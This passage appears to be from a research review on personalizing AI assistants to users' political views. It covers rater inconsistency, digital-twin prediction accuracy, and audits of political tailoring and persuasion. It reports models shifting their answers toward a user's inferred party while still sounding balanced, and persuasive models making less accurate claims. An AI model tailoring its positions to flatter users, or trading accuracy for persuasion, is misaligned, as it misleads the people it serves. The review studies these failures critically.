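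This pattern follows largely from the method Ghafouri and colleagues used, though they see it as support for their taxonomy. They called a case a nonattitude when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer one rating over another, which is easy to conclude about a greeting. Converse, however, used the term for people who have no opinion on a question that others have opinions about. Under the newer method, ratings from someone who has never thought about carbon taxes would probably count as "constructed", because the topic gives people plausible reasons to disagree.

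Only four cases involved ethical or political content, far too few to show how stable political ratings are. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Another gave 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

The time between the ratings is also unclear. After the opening message, PRISM showed two replies from the same model, and these could be identical, so some of the 44 pairs may have been on the screen together. A person looking at two identical replies might rate them differently because the task seems to call for a winner, and that difference wouldn't be evidence about whether preferences last.

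### Harm ratings and the 18.6 percent

The three pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms are better evidence. The two ratings in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing the reactor's automatic shutdown.

On average, people rated the first reactor request 15 points higher, so its wording seems to have shifted ratings in one direction. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app had almost the same average rating, yet 22 percent of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Averaging over many raters would hide these individual swings, but both kinds of instability could affect a reward model trained only on Dana's ratings.

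Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. To identify these raters, they compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. This comparison doesn't directly measure whether people give the same answer when asked again. Someone who gives 5 to a question about buying a gun legally and 95 to one about smuggling guns could look inconsistent because they noticed the difference between the two.

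The published figure of 18.6 percent seems to add two results together. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11, which makes 28 of 150, or 18.7 percent. If so, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11 percent of the verdicts. Because many prompts were borderline, removing a random half would probably have changed some too.

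The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. This is the gap between the two halves, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as the shift caused by filtering. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Still, the gap suggests that dropping raters could change what a model learns to treat as harmful. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers couldn't use them to screen raters.

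### Inattention, noise and other explanations

Some of these ratings may be careless. PRISM took people 70 minutes on average, and the PluriHarms raters answered 60 other questions before the 150 requests. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, but it could easily explain the ratings of the greeting.

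Another objection is that better statistical models can handle the noise. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a rater has a true preference and that something then sometimes reverses the recorded choice. If p is the chance that the rater truly prefers A and f is the chance of a reversal, then

P(the data show A as preferred) = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, A is recorded as preferred 74 percent of the time. With f = 0.5, that figure is 50 percent whatever p is, so the recorded choice contains no information and the method gives it no weight in training.

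Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful, but argue that the four types of rating need different treatment. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, because a noise model can in effect exclude a nonattitude by setting f to 0.5. Knowing when to do this is harder. Xu and colleagues estimate f from features of the two responses, such as their length and how strongly the model already favors one, so someone who has studied carbon taxes for years would get the same f as someone who has never thought about them.

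Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that push in the same direction, in response to the view that RLHF already works well enough because errors average out. For personalization, each user may also give too few ratings to average out even random errors. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in training data generally, or whether filtering ratings would produce better models. They argue that safety work and personalization still depend on human ratings, even though ratings may matter less as training methods change.

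PluriHarms also contains evidence that ratings aren't just noise. Li and colleagues gave 100 of a person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it received the group's average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to use high or low numbers. Either way, the model learned something about individuals that held for at least the rest of the session.

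### Choosing between the same kidney patients again

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated some questions over several days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Each of up to five sessions had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the layout so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeats.

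Response stability is the share of a person's answers to the same question that match their more common answer. Suppose Dana sees one pair of patients ten times and chooses patient A eight times. Her response stability is 0.8, so she departs from her usual answer 20 percent of the time. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when nearly all the facts favored one patient.

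An instability of 20 percent is higher than it sounds. Among Dana's ten answers, only 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 64 percent, which is close to the agreement Converse found on a typical policy item. Instability is the share of answers that differ from the person's more common one, so someone who answered by flipping a coin would average about 38 percent over ten answers, or 34 percent over six, rather than 50 percent.

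Model stability measures whether the rule behind a person's choices seems to change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's answers, then checked how often two sessions' models made the same prediction about new pairs of patients, with a correction for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If Dana's Monday and Wednesday models agree on 80 percent of new pairs and chance would give 50 percent, her model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The two models can differ even if Dana's priorities stay the same, since each is based on only 60 answers. A drop in agreement as more time passes between sessions is better evidence of change. Agreement did drop, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12).

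Keswani and colleagues found that participants with less stable views were harder to predict. They compared an unstable group, who were below the median on both kinds of stability, with participants who were above it on both. Models that were each trained on one participant's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was only 5 points for a model trained on everyone's answers, but that model was less accurate for all groups. Predictions for the unstable group also usually got worse as the training answers grew older.

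The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Their choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so it's unclear whether an AI should follow the earlier choices or the later ones.

The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions; 132 completed all five. People who return and pass attention checks are probably more careful than average, so the study may understate how unstable ordinary raters' answers are.

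### What carries over to politics

The kidney study shows that choices that seem carefully considered can change within days, even when all the relevant facts are on the screen. But the choices in the study were moral rather than political, and they were unfamiliar to most people. A person rating a reply about abortion has probably heard the arguments before and may know where their party stands, so their rating should be more stable. A reply about heating subsidies is closer to the kidney case, because most people would be weighing several considerations for the first time. The study also lasted only about a week, so it can't show how much political ratings would change over months.

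Another problem with ratings of political replies is that people rate more than the opinion expressed. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that people gave lower scores to refusals and to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." If Dana gives a reply about the carbon tax a low rating, she may disagree with it or be annoyed that the model avoided the question, and we couldn't tell which from the rating even if she gave the same one every time.

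### Cheap checks for training data

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items after at least 20 other items, preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeated ratings add $250 to a $5,000 project. For political items, some repeats should come weeks later, since a rating that stays the same for an hour may change by the next conversation.

They also recommend rewording 10 to 15 percent of the items. Showing each version to different people is inexpensive and shows whether a wording shifts the average. To see whether the wording affects Dana, developers would have to show her both versions, such as a reply that supports a "carbon tax" and an otherwise identical one that supports a "pollution fee". They could also swap the order of two replies, offer an "unsure" option, and ask separately whether she agrees with a reply and whether it is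 well written.

These checks are harder to apply to a single user. Ghafouri and colleagues think it takes 15 to 20 repeated items to estimate one person's consistency reliably. One method for adapting reward models to new users allowed 50 rated pairs per person, and 15 to 20 repeats would use up 30 to 40 percent of them. Developers could instead measure how consistent people generally are on each topic, and trust a user's single rating less on topics where most people's ratings change.

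Developers should also be careful about deleting inconsistent ratings, since a strict filter could discard many of Dana's real disagreements with her party. Giving those ratings less weight, or asking her again, would preserve more of those disagreements.

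## Tests of models that predict an individual's opinions

A digital twin has to answer questions as a particular person would, while a reward model trained on that person's ratings only has to learn which responses they like. To test a digital twin, researchers withhold some of a person's answers, give a language model other information about the person, and count how many of the withheld answers it gets right.

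### Building and scoring a twin

Most digital twins, or models that imitate a particular person, are ordinary language models with a very long prompt. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on topics such as race and policing. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's full interview transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it the same questions.

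The twins matched people's first answers 68.85 percent of the time. The participants themselves repeated those answers 81.25 percent of the time. This second figure is the self-consistency benchmark, and dividing by it gives the score that researchers usually emphasize:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's own consistency = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The idea is that we shouldn't expect a model to know Dana's answers better than she does.

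In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study, dropping 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions and switching to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also fine-tuned a smaller model by training it further on participants' answers. The last column below shows each accuracy divided by the benchmark.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
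| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographics and ideology | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model given the same information | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Someone who knew nothing about Dana could score 75 percent by always predicting the most popular answer, so it's more informative to measure how much of the gap between 75 percent and the benchmark a twin closes. The interview twins closed half of it, the twins with survey answers two-thirds, and the fine-tuned model nearly four-fifths. So these twins learned a good deal about individuals.

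Some of the predictions were not about opinions, because the General Social Survey also asks about work, family and religion. A model can infer, for example, that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Interviews helped most with questions about people's backgrounds, while other survey answers helped most with attitudes.

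Park and colleagues have not released the interviews, so outsiders can't rebuild their twins. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public alternative, built from 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions in four sessions. Its twins reached 71.7 percent accuracy. The self-consistency benchmark was 81.7 percent, so the twins achieved about 87.7 percent of it.

The result looks almost the same as the earlier one, but the scoring is more generous because near misses earn partial credit. If Dana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicts 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 83 percent. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent, which is 72 percent of the benchmark. The withheld questions also had little to do with politics. Most came from classic experiments on reasoning errors or from a study of what people would buy at various prices. The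 twins did badly on one political question. About 45 percent of participants supported more deportations, while 74 percent of the twins opposed them.

### What the benchmark hides

Suppose Dana supports the heating subsidy 80 percent of the times that anyone asks her. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A twin that always predicts support is right 80 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 118 percent. It predicts Dana's answer better than her own earlier answer does, because she may have departed from her usual answer that time. The high score doesn't show that Dana has a fixed opinion, since she only leans toward support.

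A score of exactly 100 percent requires even less. Suppose Dana has an 80–20 leaning on each of many yes-or-no questions, and her twin knows which way she leans on a share q of them. The twin's accuracy is then

0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. The twin could be wrong about which way she leans on one question in five and still score 100 percent. To score 85 percent, it would need to be right about her leaning on only 63 percent of the questions, and a coin flip would score 74 percent. These figures show that a twin can score high while often being wrong about a person's leanings, but they can't be used to correct the published scores, because real surveys mix questions on which people rarely waver with others on which they often do.

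Whether a twin can beat the benchmark depends on why people's answers vary. In Converse's black-and-white model, the best possible twin would match people with fixed views every time and guessers half the time, which is how often they match themselves. A score reliably above 100 percent of the benchmark would therefore be evidence that unstable answers reflect leanings rather than pure guesses.

Correlations have the same problem. If people's views don't change and their answers in two rounds correlate at 0.64, a model that predicted everyone's view perfectly would correlate with their answers at √0.64, or 0.8. In the 2024 version of their study, Park and colleagues divided the model's correlation by the correlation between rounds, which is too low a ceiling. In the revision, they use a correction based on the square root.

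The twins had to predict answers from the same round of the study as the interview, so a mood or news story that affected both the interview and the answers would have improved their scores. A good score doesn't show that the twin would still match Dana next year, or that she had the opinion before she was asked. A twin might correctly guess her answer about a law that doesn't exist just from knowing her party.

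### Beyond party and demographics

If a twin mainly uses Dana's party, age and education, it will give the same answers for everyone who shares them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rest of a person's data adds in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited participants from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. Accuracy again includes partial credit. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged over the outcomes.

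| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers, including those 14 facts | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be chance. They also raised the correlation, but only to 0.20. Noisy answers can't explain such a low correlation, because a perfect twin would correlate at about 0.71 even if the questions had a reliability of only 0.5.

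Newer models haven't solved this problem. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks and found accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 percent. But most correlations between predicted and actual answers across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

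Digital twins can give answers with the right average and the right spread without containing any information about individuals. If their answers were shuffled, so that Dana's twin got Eli's and Eli's got Farah's, the average and spread would stay the same, but the answers would no longer be matched to the right people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* to examine whether twins can replace some of the people in a study. In 12 reconstructed experiments, they found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. They then tried a study of what partisans believe about the other side, where knowing someone's party should help. Newer models and richer information improved some results there, but didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to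 survey. Twins that only get the averages right might still be useful to a pollster, but they would be of little use to an assistant that serves one person.

The most likely reason Park and colleagues' twins gained so much more from personal data than Peng and colleagues' twins is that the data were more relevant to the predictions. Park and colleagues' survey twins predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues' twins had to predict reactions to hiring algorithms mostly from tests of personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Similarly, Zhang and Ma found that for personality questions, a small set of relevant answers worked nearly as well as everything known about a person, while demographics alone worked worse. Dana's answers on related policies would probably help a twin predict her politics more than a longer questionnaire about the rest of her life.

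Even good digital twins overstate how closely people's opinions follow their ideology. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, participants' attitudes correlated with their ideology at 0.26 on average. The average was 0.57 for twins built from demographics and 0.38 for twins built from interviews and survey answers. Since people's views on one issue only weakly predict their views on another, a twin that links them more closely will tend to get unusual combinations of views wrong. For example, if a conservative supports a heating subsidy, her twin may wrongly predict that she opposes it.

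The richer twins did reflect the individual, though, and not just a stereotype. In a sample of 200 participants, they agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 64 percent of the time. Twins built from demographics agreed with the real person only 61 percent of the time and with the uninformed model 75 percent of the time.

### Training a model on one person's politics

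Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each person or party instead of putting answers in a prompt. The model writes a short argument and then picks an answer. It makes several attempts at each question, which are scored mainly on whether they match the real answer, and training reinforces those that score better than the others. The version that first learned from example arguments usually did best.

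The researchers scored the models with macro-F1. For each answer option, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that option that were correct with the share of actual choices of that option that the model predicted. Macro-F1 averages these scores across the options, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common answer. The table shows the best result for each group.

| Whose views | Test questions | Options | Random guessing | Best model |
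|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 American survey respondents | 12 | Yes, neutral, no | 33.3 | 45.4 |
| 6 German parties | 30 | Yes, neutral, no | 33.3 | 53.2 |
| 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates | 12 | Yes, no | 50.0 | 70.7 |

Only the Americans were ordinary citizens, and their scores were the lowest. Converse's view that politicians have more coherent opinions than the public could explain this, but so could differences between the tests. The Swiss questions had no neutral option, and the German parties supplied more training data than the Americans' 67 questions each. The comparison also lacks a measure of how often respondents would give the same answers again. If the 21 Americans would often have changed theirs, 45 may be closer to the best achievable score than it appears.

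Training didn't remove bias either. On average, the models of Swiss candidates were more conservative than the candidates themselves and closer to the center.

The arguments the models write call for even more caution than their answers, because the surveys recorded what people chose but not why, and the models supply the reasons. Before training on one right-leaning American's survey answers, a model's output rejected the claim that unequal chances in life aren't a big problem. After training, its output accepted the claim on the grounds that some inequality rewards hard work. The respondent may have agreed for a different reason. An assistant that presented such an argument to Dana as her own would encourage her to adopt it.

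### Letting a twin vote or speak

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on every bill. Developers would train it to reflect its owner's opinions, ethical intuitions and priorities. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer working for a client rather than a copy of the client. Owners could decide how much freedom to give it and step in to vote themselves.

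The proposal includes no experiment and doesn't explain how the agent would find out that its owner's views had changed. The right to step in helps only if Dana notices that her agent is about to vote the wrong way. To notice, she would have to follow the bills, and the agent is meant to spare people that work because most don't have time for it. Lavi assumes that developers will solve the problem of errors before anyone uses the system.

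Gudiño-Rosero tested a first step toward such agents with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 people chose between pairs of proposals from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Language models trained on the choices of half the participants then predicted the choices of the other half. The four best models were right 69 to 77 percent of the time.

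In this test, the models were given a person's demographics and ideology but none of that person's own choices, so they were closer to models of voter types than of individuals. They usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing voters pick Lula's proposals and conservatives pick Bolsonaro's. They also predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict. The models therefore learned more than party lines, but they may not have learned about individuals. If nearly everyone prefers one proposal to another, a model can learn that from the first half of participants and apply it to the second.

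The participants had no chance to correct the predictions, because the researchers ran the models later, on existing data. Gudiño-Rosero reports a test–retest reliability of 95 percent, but this is for the whole group's ranking of the proposals, not for any one person's choices. In some cases, the models made the same prediction less than 70 percent of the time when the two proposals swapped places, so a citizen's vote could depend on which proposal the software listed first.

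In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets among AI policy priorities, such as limiting government surveillance or requiring consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three procedures on different topics. In one, an agent asked them three questions and then argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents, which they could see. In another, they joined the discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

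Participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 with the agents, 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, and 6.1 with the single AI. The agents had stricter instructions than Lavi's would. They could say what a participant might accept, but couldn't accept a proposal on the participant's behalf or claim that the participant had said something they hadn't. But they could change the position they argued for if the discussion undermined the participant's reasons.

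The interview was the participants' main chance to influence what their agent would say. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the other agents had "steamrolled" theirs. Most agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. Their agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of accuracy, since people also defend political answers they never gave.

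Unlike the other two projects, this one measured each person's opinion twice. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each procedure, and their preferred division changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points when they took part directly. An agent that stuck to the interview would therefore have argued for a budget that the person it represented no longer fully supported. It is unclear how much of the change came from the discussion, because no group answered twice with nothing in between. Some participants may have been persuaded, and others may have given a slightly different answer the second time, as people do in ordinary surveys. In either case, an agent could show the person the final proposal and ask for their opinion again before the proposal is counted as their choice.

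## Audits and experiments on assistants that adapt to a user's politics

An assistant can use what it knows about Dana's politics without voting or speaking for her, by answering her questions differently than it would answer Eli's. To find out how often this happens, researchers send models the same question from imaginary users who differ only in their politics. Other researchers have real people talk or write with an AI and then measure whether their opinions change. Both kinds of study matter for personalization, because an assistant that adapts to Dana's views may also change them.

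### A stated opinion or a political label

Suppose Dana is a Republican who supports a heating subsidy. An assistant may be told her opinion, or it may be told only her party and guess that she opposes the subsidy. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models react to each kind of information.

The study used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one, investment in renewable energy rises by 22 percent after stricter air quality rules, while factories' compliance costs rise by 12 percent. The models being tested had to comment on the item in at most 200 words. In the baseline condition, they saw only the item. In the other conditions, the prompt added a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion with no hint of the user's group,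 or both. The groups came from a Pew Research Center typology that runs from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. Three language models scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted toward the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted toward opinions the user stated. But models that shifted more in response to the user's group tended to shift less in response to stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). The table shows how much further right three models' responses were for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones.

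| Model | User's group only | User's opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 points | −5.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 points | 10.3 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.0 points | 8.3 points |

The negative figure means that Kimi-K2.5 moved away from stated opinions, so it would look resistant to flattery in a test that used only stated opinions. When a prompt contained both kinds of information, the effects weren't additive. The average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the two separate shifts would have summed to between 6.6 and 10.5.

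Conflicts between a user's political group and stated opinion are the most relevant to personalization. When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still shifted to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. If Dana is a Republican who supports the heating subsidy, a model like that would tailor its answer to her party's views instead of her own.

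A user might not notice this adaptation, because models that reacted to a group label often changed sides while still sounding balanced. In the baseline condition, 18 percent of responses treated one position as the only defensible one. That share rose to 38 percent with a stated opinion, but only to 30 percent with a group description.

The size of these shifts probably depends on the set-up. The prompt told the model that it was writing for a user with a certain background and not to mention that background, which is likely to encourage tailoring. Two of the three models that scored the responses were also among the 13 tested. On a sample of 100 responses, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63, so the scores are better for comparing conditions than for judging individual responses.

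A model's own political leaning has little effect on how far a user can move its answers. When Fu and colleagues instructed five of the models to adopt an ideology, their starting answers changed, but the assigned ideology explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far a user could move them. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested how much the starting point can change. They gave seven leading models a 70-item political questionnaire with different instructions in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation and can also hold a user's profile. The instructions explained 88 percent of the variation in economic answers and 93 percent in social ones, while differences between models explained less than 3 percent.

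These percentages are high partly because the instructions described ideologies that were far apart and told the model to hold them ("You believe..."). A note that Dana opposes a carbon tax is a much weaker prompt. Still, the result suggests that if an assistant treats such notes as instructions, its developer's default politics won't prevent it from following them.

### Six assistants and a question about abortion

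People usually mention their political views to an assistant in passing rather than giving it a profile. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) imitated this in 7,500 scripted conversations with models from six developers. In each conversation, an imaginary user revealed a view over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The study assigned the user's view at random and kept the scripts otherwise identical.

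Two language models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without taking one. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest average scores among the user groups, excluding refusals.

| Model | Refusals | Average position, by group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
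| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate for all groups |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5's answers averaged 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing about their politics, 8.4 for strongly liberal users, and 4.8 for strongly conservative users. It moved toward both groups but only partway toward the conservatives' views. Claude varied how often it took a position, which it did in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. A study that counted refusals as neutral answers would have found most of these models centrist.

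The evidence is strongest for GPT-5.5. The other models took positions so rarely that the answers they withheld could have followed a different pattern, and only GPT-5.5's result on abortion holds under the worst-case assumption about withheld answers. A model that refused to answer may still have taken sides earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek and Mistral increasingly sided with users while users were still describing their views, before anyone asked the question.

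All six models adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain their restraint on abortion. On climate change, four of the models gave skeptics and non-skeptics nearly the same answer. Gemma avoided answering skeptics about half the time. Grok's answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 for strong skeptics. None of the models softened its condemnation of Nazism for a sympathizer.

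Timoneda also tested whether the models applied a user's views on one issue to another. All six could infer roughly how liberal or conservative users were from their remarks about abortion. But when those users then asked about gun control, only Grok's answers followed the views they had expressed on abortion. It is reassuring that the other five models' answers did not, because most people's views on one issue poorly predict their views on another.

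A new version of a model can also answer the same user differently. In February 2026, Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users answers averaging 9.2 on abortion, and moderately conservative users 1.9. By July, Grok 4.3 was giving liberals answers below 5 while still moving toward conservatives. Even if Dana's stored profile had stayed the same, its effect on the answers she got could have reversed. Timoneda reached GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok through interfaces for programmers, but the companies' own apps add further instructions and may behave differently.

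### What ChatGPT saved and what it did with it

In the audits of stated opinions and labels, researchers themselves wrote the information about the user. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, supplied it through ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. They opened three accounts, each for an imaginary user. One user held typical Republican positions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, another held the opposite positions, and the third revealed nothing. They then asked ChatGPT eight questions on other subjects.

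When the users asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT's answer to the Republican user with custom instructions included finishing border barriers, and its answer to the Democratic user included automatic voter registration. Neither user had mentioned immigration or elections. When they asked how to improve the world, its answer to the Republican user included church programs and border security. ChatGPT seems to have inferred a party's whole platform from four positions.

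The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either. The answers to the Democratic user with custom instructions were the closest to those for the blank account, at 0.32. But the Republican user's memory-based and custom-instruction answers had a similarity of 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers. The measure therefore doesn't show that a user's politics shaped the wording. The researchers also asked most questions only once per account, so some differences in content may be due to chance.

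When the researchers tried to create the memories, ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, saved political views inconsistently and sometimes inaccurately. It saved nothing when they repeated the four statements up to ten times. It saved a view on abortion after eight messages that included reasons and examples, and then saved support for diversity programs at the first mention. For the Republican user, it answered 20 messages against diversity programs with counterarguments and saved a memory only after the researchers explicitly told it to. In another case, it saved that the user wanted official vaccine information in schools and the media, rather than that the user supported vaccination. The researchers had to continue the conversation to get an accurate memory and then delete the old one.

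What ChatGPT stored depended on how the conversation went as well as on the user's opinion. It may store nothing when a user only states a view, but it stores a detailed record when the user answers its follow-up questions. The test is small and the model is old, but a record like this would give more weight to the opinions the assistant happened to ask about.

### What the companies' documents cover

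The version of OpenAI's Model Spec in force during Timoneda's experiment dealt with politics under headings such as "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rather than pursue their own idea of what benefits humanity, because the company values autonomy and intellectual freedom. But an earlier version of the Model Spec, which the Chinese developer site CSDN reposted, doesn't allow personalization to override any principle ranked above a "guideline".

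Mowshowitz thinks the October 2026 revision changes little about this. One of the revision's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that fits its arguments to Dana's party without telling her would weaken that ability, even if she liked the result.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. For political neutrality, Timoneda relies on the company's November 2025 post on even-handedness, in which it scores its own and competing models on how evenly they treat opposing positions and how often they refuse. According to Timoneda, neither this post nor the version of OpenAI's Model Spec then in force explained how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. OpenAI has since added general rules on inferred preferences.

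The companies' tests have the same gap. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, written with five different political slants, and Anthropic asks for opposing positions in paired prompts. Both companies vary the question and look at a single response. A model could pass these tests and still give Dana and Eli different answers to the same question.

### Conversations that try to persuade

Adapting to a user matters more if the answers influence what the user thinks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which were told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

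With only a basic instruction to be persuasive, the models moved opinions by about 8.3 points compared with a control group. An instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Models that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also made their claims less accurate.

Personalizing the arguments added only 0.43 points on average, and none of the three methods tested added more than 1 point. The methods were putting the person's initial rating and reasons in the prompt, training models on conversations that included this and other personal information, and using a reward model to pick the response most likely to persuade that person.

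The researchers also recontacted participants from one of the experiments a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is a fairly lasting change from one short conversation, though most of the shift was temporary.

Other evidence on personalized arguments is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, while *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that people rated political messages as more persuasive when they matched their ideology. A person one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used a liberal message instead of a conservative one. But people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds, and they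 may simply have liked hearing their own values.

The small effect in the British experiments doesn't mean that sycophancy is harmless. In those experiments, the model used personal information to argue for a position the researchers had chosen, regardless of the participant's view. An adaptive assistant chooses the position to fit the person. If it wrongly believes that Dana supports the carbon tax, which side it argues for could matter more than how well it tailors the arguments.

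Conversations with AI can also influence votes. Timoneda cites work by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) in which dialogues with AI changed people's candidate preferences as well as their policy views. Newer models may be more persuasive than the ones in these studies, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI now persuades people better than expert humans do in text conversations. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. An assistant that shares Dana's apparent politics is unlikely to strike Dana as biased.

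AI can also influence people's opinions without a conversation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomized experiment with 2,004 people in which an AI summary at the top of a page of search results moved readers' opinions on public issues and policies toward the summary's position.

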